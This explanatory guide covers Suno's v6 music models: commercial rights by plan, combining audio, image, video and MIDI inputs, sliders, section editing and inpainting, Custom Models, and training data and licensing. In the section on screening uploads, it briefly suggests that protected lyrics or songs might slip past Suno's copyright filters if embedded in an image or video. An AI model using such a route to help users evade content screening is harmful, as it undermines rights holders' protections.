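The assignment that ConductAtlas captured lists only Pro and Premier, the two paid plans at the time, and not Platinum. Suno probably intends it to cover Platinum subscribers too, since it advertises the same commercial rights for all three plans and includes everything from Premier in Platinum. Still, Platinum subscribers who pay $120 a month and plan to sell their music have reason to check that the current terms list their plan.

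Owning a generated song gives a subscriber little protection if someone claims that it infringes an existing one. On Suno's pricing and rights pages, Crosley found no promise to defend or reimburse subscribers. The terms also limit Suno's total liability to what the user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. A Pro subscriber on monthly billing pays $60 over six months, so the limit is $100.

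### What a free account can do with a v6-mini song

Users on the free plan, which Suno's help pages sometimes call Basic, can play their v6-mini songs, publish them on Suno and share them by link. According to Suno's *What rights do I have with the free plan?*, they can also use a song in a personal project that earns no money. They can't use it commercially, which according to Suno's *What is non-commercial use?* includes selling it, putting it on Spotify or using it on a YouTube channel that earns money. The terms also require them to credit Suno.

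Downloading the file is harder. In August, Suno promised every free account up to seven trial downloads for life. A help article from November, which Crosley cites, limits this to accounts created before 3 September 2026. Newer accounts, including those of everyone who signed up because of v6, "may occasionally receive trial downloads", with no number given.

For example, a new user might make a song for a wedding slideshow. The terms permit this because it is personal use, but the slideshow software needs a file. Without a trial download, the user would have to buy a download, which Crosley says free accounts can do, or send the guests a link. Suno's *Why can't I download wav files?*, which predates the download limits, says free users get only a compressed MP3.

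Free users can extend a song, cover it or change its speed. According to Suno's pricing page, only subscribers can replace or add a section, but Suno also says all three models can make edits requested in plain language. It hasn't explained whether a free user can get a new chorus that way.

Suno's pages are also inconsistent about Voices, which lets people generate songs in their own singing voice. On 7 August 2026, Suno announced in a release note that free accounts could try it. By 25 November, the pricing page listed Voices as not included in the free plan. Suno may have ended the trial, or it may still offer a small sample that it doesn't count as part of the plan. Crosley advises checking the Create form on the account itself.

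## How do the models make a song from audio, images or video?

A prompt for any of the v6 models can contain text, recordings, images, video, playlists and songs already on Suno. Users can include several of these in one request, with instructions on how to combine them. One of Suno's examples is a request for a song "based on this image, this audio and my journal entry".

A recording can supply a melody for the new song, but a photograph contains no notes, so the model has to generate all the music.

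### Combining several inputs in one prompt

In Simple Mode, the user attaches the files, describes in the text box what each one is for, and presses Create. Suno charges more than the usual 10 credits for a prompt with "many images and videos", but doesn't specify the number or the extra charge.

Suppose a songwriter wants a country song about the sale of her grandfather's house. She has a 20-second voice memo of herself humming a tune, a photograph of the porch at dusk and a diary entry from the day of the sale. She could attach all three and ask only for a song, but that would leave it to the model whether the tune goes in the verse or the chorus, whether her humming stays audible and whether the diary is sung word for word.

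A better prompt would settle those questions: "Use the hummed tune as the chorus melody, but leave out the humming. Take only the mood from the photo. Write new lyrics from the diary entry, without names, and keep the line about the porch light. Make it a slow country song with banjo and a low female voice."

| Input | What it could contribute | What the user should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Voice memo | Melody, rhythm, sometimes the sound itself | Which part to use, where it goes, and whether to keep the original sound |
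| Photograph | Subject and mood | Whether to sing about the scene or only match its mood |
| Diary entry | Story, phrases, mood | Whether to quote it or write new lyrics from it |
| Video | Subject, mood and pace | Which moment matters, and whether to use the soundtrack |
| Suno song or playlist | Style, or particular parts of a song | Which qualities to borrow |

The inputs may also conflict. If the photograph shows a party but the diary entry is sad, the songwriter should say which one sets the mood, because Suno hasn't explained how the models weigh them. She could also start with the memo and the text, then add the photograph in a second request and the diary entry in a third. That would normally cost 30 credits in total and give her two versions at each stage, making it easier to notice if an input changes the song in a way she doesn't want.

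iPhone users have a shortcut for two of these inputs. They can share a recording from Apple's Voice Memos app, which Suno attaches to the Create form as audio, or share a page from the Notes app. Suno puts the text of a note in the lyrics field, so a diary entry that arrives this way may end up as the lyrics themselves. If the songwriter wants new lyrics, she should paste the entry into the Simple Mode box and say so.

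### Which inputs are new

Suno accepted most of these inputs before v6, but through separate tools. It introduced audio uploads in the summer of 2024, first for subscribers and then for everyone. In autumn 2024 it released Suno Scenes, which turned photos and videos into soundtracks and was initially available only on iPhones in the United States. In May 2026, Suno's App Store listing still advertised music from "prompts, images, or videos".

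| Input or tool | Earlier form | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Audio uploads, summer 2024 | Users can combine them with pictures and other songs |
| Photos and video | Suno Scenes, autumn 2024 | They can be one part of a longer prompt |
| Playlists | Inspire, 2025 | Users can add other inputs and instructions |
| Two existing songs | Mashup, between October 2025 and January 2026 | Users can say which part to take from each |
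| A section of a song | Sample, released with Mashup | Users can describe the section and its use in words |
| MIDI files | Suno Studio, August 2026 | The Create page accepts them since November |

Suno's *V4.5*, an index of help articles for the v4.5 model, lists Inspire, which made a new song in the style of a playlist. Users started Mashup or Sample by right-clicking on a song and choosing the command from the menu.

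With the older tools, the songwriter would have needed several steps. She could have uploaded the memo and made a Cover to keep its tune, but she would have had to write lyrics from the diary herself or generate them with Suno's lyrics tool, and then describe the photograph's mood in the style text. Now she can do all of this in one request, though she has fewer chances to correct the result along the way.

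### What a recording can supply

A recording gives the model more musical information than any other input except MIDI. Suno can extend the recording, make a Cover of it, or build something new around a short sample of it.

The autoregressive method that Suno used before v6 is well suited to extending an uploaded recording. Software converts the upload into the same kind of compressed pieces that the model generates, and the model continues the sequence as if it had generated the opening itself.

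Suno's early help article *What does Upload Audio do?* gives the example of extending a four-bar drum loop. The user uploads the loop, confirms that they own it and chooses Extend. They turn on the instrumental option, describe a style and set the new music to begin at the six-second mark. Suno returns two instrumentals that use the drums as an introduction.

A Cover is harder, because the model must keep the tune but change the sound. One established method reduces the recording to a chromagram, which shows how strongly each of the 12 notes of the Western scale sounds at each moment, regardless of octave. If the songwriter hums an A at 220 hertz and a banjo plays an A at 440 hertz, both appear as the same note. The chromagram preserves much of the melody and discards most of what makes the recording sound like humming.

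It also discards the pitches between those 12 notes, which Shulman wanted Suno's models to be able to produce. Suno may therefore use a different method, but it hasn't described how Cover works. When it introduced Cover in 2024, Suno suggested trying it on a recording of singing, humming or playing. Suno also said that Cover sometimes returned the original song.

Suno has raised its limits on upload length several times. The early article allows clips of 6 to 60 seconds, or up to 120 seconds for subscribers. Suno's later article, *How to Use*, lists the same 60-second maximum for free users but 8 minutes for subscribers. According to the pricing page as Crosley read it, free accounts now allow up to 8 minutes and paid plans up to 30.

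Thirty minutes is nearly four times as long as the longest song the models can make in one request. The extra length is useful when the user has a recording of a whole rehearsal, wants one good idea from it, and can say when it occurs.

Users can also send audio to Suno through AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. With a connector that Suno released in beta on 28 October 2026, people on any plan can upload a voice memo or a loop through the assistant and have Suno make a song from it.

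### Mashups and sampling

A mashup combines parts of two or more songs. Shulman's example in the v6 announcement is a request to take the vocals from one song and the drums from another, add new lyrics about losing control and turn the result into 1980s synthwave.

For this request, the model has to generate a new vocal performance, because the recorded one contains the old words. "The vocals" must then mean the singer's voice, the melody or the manner of singing. A user who cares about one of these in particular should name it.

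The drums could come from the original recording, but they would have to match the tempo of the vocals. If the drums are at 120 beats per minute and the vocals at 100, a four-beat bar lasts 2 seconds in the drums and 2.4 seconds in the vocals. Software can stretch the drums by 20%, or the model can generate a new part with a similar pattern and sound at the slower tempo. Stretching keeps the original performance, although large changes can make it sound unnatural. A new part may sound cleaner but can change the rhythm the user liked. Suno hasn't said which approach v6 takes.

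Shulman's example of sampling is "Sample the riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar, build a beat around it". The software has to find the riff, separate the guitar from the other instruments and generate drums that match its timing. The request gives only a start time, so the model also has to determine where the riff ends. The user could avoid this by giving an end time. For example, a riff of four four-beat bars at 96 beats per minute lasts 10 seconds, so the request could specify the guitar from 0:45 to 0:55.

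Engadget reported at launch that sampling is more precise in the new models, but gave no measurement. Crosley's guide still says that users can't isolate and reuse individual sounds precisely on Suno, but his tests ended with v5.5, so they don't show whether v6 can do this. Users can check by comparing the new song with the original riff. If a note or its timing has changed, the model has probably generated an imitation.

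Suno recommends Max Mode for applying one song's style to another. A mashup may be harder to sell than an ordinary song, because Suno's terms restrict the commercial use of Remixes and its release notes group mashups with covers and extensions as ways to remix a song.

### Starting from MIDI

A MIDI file contains instructions for playing music rather than recorded sound. For each note, it records the pitch, the timing and how hard the player struck the key. A file might specify middle C on the first beat, held for half a beat, at a strength of 80 out of 127. The same instructions can produce the sound of a piano, a trumpet or a banjo.

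Suno began accepting MIDI files on the Create page on 4 November (*Start Songs with MIDI*, 2026). The user drags a file onto the page or selects MIDI from the plus menu, then tells the model how closely to follow it. For example, the model can play the notes exactly as written or develop a short motif. Suno calls this a much more precise starting point than any other way of creating on the platform.

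For the country song, a MIDI file would remove some of the guesswork in the voice memo. A hummed note may waver between two pitches, so the software has to infer which one the songwriter meant, whereas a MIDI file specifies the pitch. However, she needs a keyboard or music software to make the file, and it won't capture the breath and hesitation in her voice.

At launch, MIDI input worked only in Simple Mode with v6-wild, on the desktop website and for Pro and Premier subscribers, according to the help article that Crosley quotes. The pairing is odd, because MIDI is the most exact kind of input and Suno describes v6-wild as its least predictable model. The two can work together if the notes stay fixed and only the instruments and arrangement vary. Suno has published no test of how accurately v6-wild follows a MIDI file, so a user who wants every note preserved would need to compare the result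 with the file.

Premier subscribers can also import, record and edit MIDI in Suno Studio, a feature added in version 2.0 in August 2026. In September, Suno said it had made the conversion from MIDI to audio faster and more accurate.

### How a picture becomes music

Developers have two main ways to turn a picture into music. They can give the music model either a description of the picture written by software or a numerical representation of the picture.

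The first way needs no change to a model that already makes music from text, because the model receives only text and not the songwriter's photograph. An image-recognition model might describe the photograph as an empty wooden porch at dusk with one lamp lit. A language model could then turn that description into a style text such as "slow country, sparse banjo, warm and nostalgic" and perhaps some ideas for lyrics.

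Adobe's Firefly service shows part of this process to the user. According to Adobe's *Generate music*, someone who uploads a video receives a suggested text prompt, which they can edit before Firefly makes the soundtrack, for example if the prompt misdescribes the video.

This method loses anything the description leaves out. The word "dusk" doesn't specify the exact colour of the light, and a short summary of a video may omit the moment when a slow scene becomes a chase. A longer description preserves more, but it can also give the music model too many instructions to follow.

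The second method begins with an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers can train encoders on matching pairs, such as pictures and their captions or videos and their soundtracks. Training moves the embeddings in matching pairs closer together and those in mismatched pairs further apart.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the porch photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a slow country song (0.6, 0.8) and a fast techno track (−0.6, 0.8). Each list has a length of 1, so multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1:

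photo and country = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

photo and techno = 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The photograph is close to the country song and unrelated to the techno track. For the music model to generate new music from the photograph, developers train it to take a picture's embedding as part of its prompt, much as it takes text. Each choice of sound then depends partly on the photograph. Developers can skip training the music model on pictures if pictures and captions share one set of embeddings, because a model that has learned to use a caption's embedding can then accept a picture's instead.

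For video, the software can make an embedding for each frame it samples. A 30-second clip at 24 frames per second has 720 frames, but sampling one per second leaves 30. The embeddings are in order, so the music model can learn to change the music when the picture changes. Processing 30 frames still takes more computation than processing one photograph, which may be one reason Suno charges more for prompts with many images and videos.

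An embedding can preserve qualities that nobody put into words, but a user can't read or correct it. The output also depends on how images and music were paired in the model's training data. If most sunsets in that data came with soft strings, the model may produce soft strings for a sunset that the user associates with a punk concert. With either method, the most reliable fix is to describe the wanted style in text along with the picture.

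Suno has not said which method it uses, and it could combine them. Engadget says the new models better understand different kinds of input, which is consistent with either method. Suno's earlier models already used language models to expand style cues, so describing pictures in words would have been a small addition. Google DeepMind's *Prompt guide* presents image prompts for its own music model, Lyria 3, as a way to capture a picture's "musical mood", which doesn't reveal the method either.

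A photograph has no correct melody for either method to find. Video adds pace, since fast cuts suggest a faster song than one long shot does. Suno doesn't promise in its announcement or FAQ that the music will change at a particular cut or end with the clip, so someone scoring a film should expect to edit the result. Suno's first audio-upload tool accepted video clips as well as audio files, but Suno hasn't explained whether the v6 models use an attached video's soundtrack or only its pictures.

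To test whether her photograph makes a difference, the songwriter could run the same text several times with the picture and several times without it, then ask a friend to sort the songs without knowing which are which. If the friend does no better than chance, the photograph adds little that a listener can hear. Five requests of each kind would normally use 100 credits and produce 20 songs.

### Screening uploads and prompts

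Suno requires users to have the rights to what they upload, and it checks some material automatically. Shulman (2026) wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno works with Audible Magic, Musixmatch and other companies to screen uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use. Audible Magic specialises in recognising recordings and Musixmatch in lyrics, so presumably Audible Magic screens the audio and Musixmatch screens the lyrics.

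Software usually recognises a recording by its fingerprint, a compact pattern computed from the sound. It compares an upload's fingerprint with those in a database of known recordings, so it can find a match even if the file has a new name or format.

However, a person humming a famous tune makes a new recording with a different fingerprint. To catch it, the software would have to compare melodies, which is harder because many songs share short phrases. A fingerprint also identifies the recording, not the person uploading it, so a musician could trigger a match by uploading their own released song. Shulman doesn't say how often the screening misses protected material or blocks a legitimate upload.

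Shulman wrote that Suno removes artists' names from written prompts and redirects the request towards a description of musical characteristics. A request for a ballad by a famous singer might become one for a slow piano ballad with a powerful female voice. Suno also left artists' names out of the descriptions it used for training, so that its models wouldn't learn to connect a name with a sound.

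Brody told Axios at the launch of v6 that Suno still blocks people from directly prompting for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song. But a user can describe the same voice, instruments and period without naming the artist or song, and people also use such descriptions legitimately to ask for original music.

With the v6 models, users may be able to get protected material past Suno's screening by putting it in an image or video. Shulman's two posts mention screening for audio files and lyrics but not for images or video. Someone could attach a photograph of a printed lyric sheet, or a video with a hit song playing in the background. Suno may extract and check the words and sound in these files, but it hasn't said so.

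Suno's guidelines prohibit trying to recreate existing songs, uploading material without the right to use it, and using another person's voice or likeness without permission. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and Suno may refer serious cases to the authorities.

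## How can a user steer and correct the result?

Users can influence a song before they press Create by choosing the model, writing the prompt and adjusting the sliders. Afterwards, they can replace the parts that went wrong. Editing makes more sense when most of the song is good, and generating it again with new settings makes more sense when the whole song is wrong.

### The settings before generation

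| Control | What it changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | The style text itself | 0 leaves the text as typed |
| Weirdness | How conventional the music is | Safe to Chaos, with 50% as "normal" |
| Style Influence | How closely the music follows the style text | Loose to Strong |
| Audio Influence | How closely the music follows an uploaded recording | Appears only with an audio upload |
| Max Mode | How much Suno spends on a request | On or off |

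Suno says Variety works by "adjusting and updating your style prompts" and advises setting it to 0 for full control of the wording. An older Suno feature, the Prompt Enhancement Helper, gives an idea of what rewriting can do. In an example from Blake Crosley, it expanded "indie rock, energetic" into a description with driving guitars, punchy drums and a youthful mood. That helps a user who typed only a few words, but it can spoil a carefully chosen description.

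The Weirdness and Style Influence sliders affect the music but not the text. On v5.5 and earlier models, Crosley found that low Weirdness gave polished, conventional songs, while high Weirdness gave more inventive but less coherent ones. Jack Righteous' *How to Use Suno's Advanced Sliders*, a guide to v5, warns that too much Style Influence can make the phrasing less varied. The two sliders resemble sampling temperature and guidance strength, though Suno hasn't explained how they work.

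Audio Influence is a single slider for everything in a recording, so it can't keep the tune of a hummed voice memo while removing the humming. A songwriter who wants that has to ask for it in words.

Suno recommends Max Mode for long songs, close covers, style transfer and consistent vocals. Max Mode uses extra credits, but Suno does not say how many. The simplest way to find out is to compare the credit balance before and after one request.

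Instead of using Max Mode, a user can make more ordinary requests. If a Max Mode request cost 20 credits, for example, the same credits would buy two ordinary requests, which produce four songs. For a short sketch, four ordinary attempts are probably more useful than two made with Max Mode. But if the singer's voice keeps changing in a six-minute song, extra attempts may all have the same fault, and Max Mode is more likely to help.

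### How the settings interact with the choice of model

Variety changes the instructions before they reach the model, while v6-wild tends to stray from whatever prompt it receives. If a requested banjo is missing from the result, either could be the cause.

| | Variety at 0 | Variety raised |
|---|---|---|
| v6 | Follows the user's own words closely | Follows a rewritten description closely |
| v6-wild | Starts from the user's own words and departs from them | Departs from a description that Suno has already changed |

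With a high Variety setting, v6 could follow its instructions perfectly and still leave out the banjo, because the rewriting had already removed it. With v6-wild and a high setting, the user can't tell whether the model or the rewriting left it out. Users can find out what caused a change by keeping Variety at 0 while comparing models, and keeping the same model while testing Variety.

Suno has a video for people who preferred an older model, which has them start with v6-wild and the Variety control. In the video's description, which Crosley quotes, Suno warns that the goal is "not to make v6 behave exactly like an older model".

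### Changing one thing at a time

The same prompt gives different songs each time, so comparing one pair of versions reveals little about a setting's effect. Suppose a banjo turns up in half of all songs regardless of the setting. With one request at each of two settings, the chance that both songs from the new setting have a banjo and both from the old setting lack it is 1 in 16, or about 6%. With two requests at each setting, the chance that all four new songs have a banjo and all four old ones lack it falls to 1 in 256. Two requests per setting, which normally cost 20 credits, are therefore a sensible minimum.

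A user whose results are dull could work through these steps, stopping as soon as a song is interesting:

1. Make a baseline with v6, Variety at 0 and the other sliders in the middle.
2. Replace a vague style text such as "sad country" with a specific one: "slow country, sparse banjo, low female voice, dry recording".
3. Keep that text and raise Variety, so that Suno suggests other directions.
4. Return Variety to 0 and raise Weirdness from 50% to about 70%.
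5. Return Weirdness to 50% and run the same text in v6-wild.

Together, the five steps would normally use 100 credits and return 20 songs. The specific text comes early because vague requests often lead to dull results. Crosley found that Suno's earlier models filled every unspecified detail with the most popular default and drifted towards pop.

The opposite problem, ignored instructions, calls for a different order:

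1. Switch from v6-wild to v6 if necessary.
2. Set Variety to 0.
3. Shorten the style text. Crosley got his best results with four to seven descriptors, and longer lists produced a muddy compromise.
4. Move instructions to the controls made for them. Under Advanced Options, Vocal Gender selects a male or female singer and Exclude lists unwanted instruments.
5. Raise Style Influence.
6. Turn on Max Mode if the song begins correctly and drifts later.

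Some requests fail at any setting. According to Blake Crosley's *Suno's Style of Music Field and Style Influence Slider*, written before v6, Suno matched "127 BPM" only roughly, ignored mixing terms such as sidechain compression, and often failed to follow negative instructions such as "no drums". Suno showed no error message, so users could spend credits without learning that their wording was the problem.

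Exclude applies to the whole track, so it would not help the songwriter who wants no drums before the second verse. She could describe the arrangement in the prompt. If the drums still come in too early but the song is otherwise good, it makes more sense to replace the first verse than to generate a new song.

### Editing part of a finished song

Early on, Suno told users in help pages such as *Can I change the voice or lyrics in my song?* that they couldn't really change either one, because a song was a single audio file. They had to reuse the prompt and make a new song. From October 2024, subscribers could regenerate a passage of 10 to 30 seconds (Suno's *Replace Section*, 2024). They chose between two versions, and Suno then built a new full song around the chosen one (Suno's *Can I replace a section of a song?*). Suno added the Song Editor in June 2025.

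In the Song Editor, the user marks the time range. Suno describes the steps for replacing a section:

1. Select a section or highlight a region on the waveform.
2. Choose Replace and describe the change, for example "Make this section sound dreamier", or press Quick Replace for a new version without a description.
3. Listen to the alternatives and generate more if none of them works.
4. Drag the boundary line to adjust the transition between old and new sound.

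To change the lyrics in the editor, the user highlights a region, chooses Edit Lyrics, types the new text and regenerates that region. The user can also move a verse or insert a new section with a chosen number of beats.

With the v6 family, users can ask for the change in Simple Mode instead. Shulman's examples include having a gospel choir take over the chorus and changing the word "love" in the lyrics to "light".

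The software now has to find the passage. A song may have three choruses and use the word "love" nine times, and Suno doesn't explain whether a request to change "love" applies to one instance or all of them. The user can avoid the ambiguity by naming the place, as in "In the second chorus only, change 'love is waiting' to 'light is waiting'." According to Crosley, Suno's connector for AI assistants can report when each lyric occurs, so Suno has the information to locate a word.

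Plain-language requests work well for changes that are easy to describe, such as a different singer in the bridge. The Song Editor is better for faults that are hard to describe, such as a click at 1:42 or a guitar note that lasts too long. It also lets the user compare several replacements and adjust the join by hand.

Shulman promises that an edit leaves the rest of the song alone. Subscribers can check this with WAV files of both versions and an audio program that can invert a waveform (turn it upside down). If they line up the original with an inverted copy of the edited version and play them together, identical passages cancel to silence. A faint hiss could come from compressing and decoding the audio again, but clear drums or singing outside the edited region would mean that the model generated those parts again.

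It's unclear whether any of this works on a free account, because Suno advertises editing for all the v6 models but its pricing table excludes section editing from the Free plan. The exclusion predates v6. In June 2026, Suno's *Start making music for free* listed advanced editing only for Pro and Premier. A free user could use one request to test a plain-language edit. If it fails, Extend is available on every plan and can replace everything after a chosen point, which is enough if the fault is near the end.

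### How audio inpainting works

The general technique for replacing a passage is audio inpainting: a model fills a gap in a recording with new sound that fits what comes before and after. The software first makes a mask, a list with a 1 for every moment to keep and a 0 for every moment to replace. Multiplying the song by the mask leaves only the sound outside the gap:

known sound = mask × song

For a chorus that runs from 1:00 to 1:20, the mask is 0 during those 20 seconds and 1 everywhere else. The mask multiplies the chorus by 0, so any chorus would give the same known sound. The right chorus can't be found from the equation alone, so the software needs a model that has learned which continuations are plausible music.

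Turland, Moliner and Välimäki (2026), in *Music Inpainting With Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion*, explain how a diffusion model can do this without special training. The model starts from noise and estimates the finished song at every pass. The software compares each estimate with the known sound and corrects the next pass:

correction = pull towards plausible music + pull towards the known sound

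The second pull measures errors only outside the gap. It affects the gap indirectly, because the model has learned how the parts of a song relate to each other. When the gap is short, the neighbouring sound leaves few possibilities for what can fill it. The method becomes less reliable in gaps longer than about 300 milliseconds, where the new sound can be smooth from moment to moment while its melody or rhythm drifts away from the song.

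At 96 beats per minute, 300 milliseconds is less than half a beat. A chorus of eight four-beat bars lasts 20 seconds, about 67 times as long. Turland and colleagues ran their model without a prompt, but a Suno user also supplies lyrics and a description. Such guidance can reduce the drift, so their threshold doesn't transfer directly to Suno.

Their own remedy is to search the rest of the recording for a passage whose surroundings resemble those of the gap, then add a third pull towards that passage. If the second chorus is missing, the first will often be the best guide. In tests on music from several genres, this method outperformed two widely used diffusion methods on acoustic measures, and listeners found its results more plausible. It is better suited to repairs than to changes such as adding a gospel choir, because it pulls the result towards music already in the recording.

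Suno may use a different method. To fill a gap in a recording, an autoregressive model, the type Suno used before v6, needs the sound both before and after the gap as input. Without the sound after the gap, the model can't make the new section lead into the rest of the recording.

### Where edits fail

A replaced section has to join the existing song at both ends, while an extension joins it only at the start. *MuseControlLite*, a 2025 paper on a music model with added controls, reports a test that kept the first and last five seconds of a clip and generated the middle. The result sounded about as realistic as a continuation, but the model had more trouble following musical instructions, perhaps because it had to handle both transitions. If the last chorus is weak, extending the song from just before it may therefore be easier than replacing it and keeping the old ending.

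The model has less to match when a join falls in a short silence or just before the first beat of a bar. If the join falls in the middle of a held note or a ringing cymbal, the new section has to continue that exact sound. On the older models, Crosley allowed two to five attempts for a clean transition. In one of his songs, the move from verse to chorus was too abrupt, and he fixed it on his second try at replacing a four-second window.

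Changing even one word of a lyric is hard because the new word has to fit in the time the old one took. According to *MeloDISinger* (2026), a paper on editing singing voices, most methods for editing sung words don't guarantee this, so the voice can fall out of time with the accompaniment. Some also reuse the duration of each speech sound in the old word, which works only if the new word has the same number of sounds.

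Suno's example of replacing "love" with "light" is an easy case because each word has one syllable and three speech sounds, and both begin with an L. Replacing "love" with "forgiveness" would squeeze three syllables into the space of one. The system in *MeloDISinger* divides the old word's duration among the new word's sounds. If the old word lasted 0.6 seconds and the new one has three sounds with shares of 20%, 60% and 20%, those sounds last 0.12, 0.36 and 0.12 seconds, and the next word starts on time. A longer word may still feel rushed, so a songwriter who needs one could rewrite the whole line.

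Developers also limit how much they replace at once. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for generating and editing speech. For lyric edits, its system masks only the stretch that contains the changed words and gives the model the complete new lyrics and the original melody. *ACE-Step* (2025) recommends small edits to prevent distortion, with several in sequence for a larger rewrite. A Suno user can do the same by changing one line and checking it before changing the next.

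Inpainting is a poor tool for changing something throughout a song, such as the singer. *SongCraft* (Liu, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed at Meta that is trained to rebuild a song from separate attributes, including the timing of each word, the vocal melody, the chords and the singer's voice. The user changes one attribute, and the model rebuilds the audio with the others fixed. Users don't have to mark where an edit starts and ends, but the more closely the model can reproduce the original, the harder the song becomes to change. On Suno, a Cover is the documented way to restyle a whole song while keeping its melody.

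When a user edits an older song, the new section may also not match the sound around it, because Suno has retired the models that made the song and generates the new section with a v6 model. If it doesn't match, making a Cover of the entire song would at least mean that the same model generates every section.

### Custom Models

Sliders and edits apply to one song at a time. A Custom Model carries a subscriber's style from one song to the next.

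To make a custom model, a subscriber chooses Create Custom Model from the model menu and uploads at least six songs. The subscriber must own the rights to all of them, according to Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5*. Tuning takes about two to five minutes, and the custom model then appears in the model menu. Each subscriber can have up to three. Suno hasn't described the tuning method, but the short tuning time suggests that it changes only a small part of the model or adds a small set of new parameters.

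Six four-minute songs contain only 24 minutes of music, so the choice of songs matters. Crosley recommends keeping to one style, because a mixture of folk, techno and film music gives the model no clear direction. But if the six songs are too similar, the model may copy details as well as the style, such as a guitar pattern that opens every upload. Subscribers can check what the tuning contributes by running the same prompt in both the Custom Model and ordinary v6.

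Since 15 October 2026, Premier subscribers have been able to share a Custom Model with up to 10 people. Collaborators use their own credits and keep the songs they make, but they can't hear the training songs, change the model or pass it on. They lose access if the owner deletes the model or lets the subscription end. In the same release, Suno announced that Custom Models could take "2x the inputs", but didn't give the new maximum. An older help page still describes the models as private.

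Suno moved existing Custom Models to v6 automatically. Existing songs didn't change, but the models may now handle the same uploads differently, and subscribers can't return to the v5.5 versions. Someone halfway through an album should compare a new test song with the finished tracks before making the rest.

### Which advice still applies to v6

Suno has written new instructions for some features, while other advice comes from models that nobody can use any more.

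| Advice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Set Variety to 0 to keep the style text as typed | Suno, for the v6 family |
| Use Max Mode for long songs and close covers | Suno, for the v6 family |
| Request section and lyric changes in plain language | Suno, for the v6 family |
| Replace a section in the Song Editor | Steps from before v6, though Suno confirms that the tool now runs on v6 |
| Treat 50% Weirdness as normal | Suno, before v6; its November 2026 documentation still lists the slider |
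| Mark sections with labels in the web Lyrics Editor | Suno, July 2026, when v5.5 was current |
| Set the song length with the Duration slider | Suno, July 2026, for v5.5 only |
| Use four to seven style descriptors | Crosley, from v5.5 and earlier |
| Put section tags in square brackets | Crosley and other users, from v5.5 and earlier |

Bracketed tags are short directions that users type among the lyrics, such as [Chorus] before the words of a chorus or [Guitar Solo] between two verses. Users also add details after a colon, for example [Verse: whispered vocals, acoustic guitar only]. Crosley found that on the older models, tags made a song's structure much more consistent, and repeating the chorus's words under a second chorus tag made its melody more likely to return.

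Suno suggested the tags [drum break] and [female vocals] in its 2024 release notes, but it has published no guidance on tags for the v6 family. These tags may well still work, since the new models are supposed to understand more of the language musicians use. Crosley suggests testing a tag by running the same lyrics and style text with and without it, in v6 with Variety at 0, and trusting only a difference that appears every time.

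## What were the models trained on, and why were the older ones withdrawn?

Suno trained its older models on recordings it had copied without permission. When it settled a lawsuit with Warner Music Group in November 2025, it agreed to replace those models with licensed ones. Suno says it trained the v6 family from scratch on music from its partners and on data about what users like.

### What Suno says it used

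Jack Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the training data contains nothing from Universal Music Group or Sony Music Entertainment, the other two major record companies. He said licensed music and user data went into the models, but put the most emphasis on technical advances and what the team had learned about what users want.

Descriptions of the training data vary. Brody told Axios that it consisted of licensed Warner music and user data. Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, a summary of a New York Times article, describes the new model as trained primarily on Warner recordings. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reports Suno's claim that it used only "partner data", which leaves out the user data Brody mentioned. Warner was evidently the main supplier at launch, but Suno hasn't given the proportions. According to The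 Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Suno also didn't say which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

Outsiders therefore can't check that Universal's and Sony's recordings are absent. The two companies could identify their music in the older models' training data only after a lawsuit gave them access to it. They then searched the data with audio fingerprinting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*.

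A recording and the song it contains have separate copyrights, which often belong to different companies. For example, a Warner singer may have recorded a song that Sony's publishing business owns. It's also unclear from Brody's statement whether Suno excluded such recordings.

### How a choice between two songs becomes a training signal

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this user data is preference data, not audio that users uploaded. Suno hasn't listed the signals it uses to tell which of the two versions a user preferred, but they could include playing one version to the end or deleting the other.

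Developers usually turn such choices into a training signal with a reward model, a separate model that gives each version a score. The difference between two scores predicts the user's choice:

probability that the user prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a songwriter requests a country song, and the reward model gives version A a score of 1.2 and version B a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted chance that she prefers A is 62%. If she chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. In the standard method, the size of the change depends on how unexpected the choice was:

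change in each score = learning rate × (1 − predicted probability of the version chosen)

The learning rate is a small number set by the developers. At 0.1, each score moves by 0.1 × 0.62, or about 0.06, and the predicted preference for A falls to 59%. If she had chosen A, as predicted, each score would have moved by only about 0.04. (In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters rather than the scores themselves, so one choice also affects the scores of similar songs.)

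Once trained on millions of choices, the reward model can score songs that no user has heard, and developers can tune the song generator towards high scores. A single choice is weak evidence, since the user may have played only the first version or clicked the wrong one. These errors matter less in a large collection, unless they all favour the same position. If many users play only the first version, for example, the reward model's scores could reflect a song's position rather than its quality.

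Training a reward model for music requires the audio of both versions and the user's choice between them. Until September 2026, Suno's older models generated that audio, so preference data can depend on models trained without permission even if it contains no uploads or commercial recordings.

### What the terms of service allow

Suno's terms permit much more than the use it describes for v6. Users grant Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over "any and all Content", according to the terms quoted by Music Business Worldwide. This covers what users submit and what Suno generates from it. Suno may use this content for purposes that include improving its AI models, and another clause lets it train models on a user's submissions without asking again.

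If the songwriter uploads a voice memo of herself humming, Suno may therefore use the recording to train a later model. Suno's statement about preference data describes what it did for the v6 family and doesn't limit how it may train later models. Because the licence is irrevocable, she can't withdraw permission by cancelling her subscription, and can keep a recording out of future training only by not uploading it.

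### What each partner supplied

According to Brody, Warner decided which of its music to provide for training. Gizmodo's *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* reports that the settlement lets Warner's artists and songwriters choose whether to contribute their music and likenesses to Suno's platform. Neither account explains whether an artist could keep a particular recording out of the training data.

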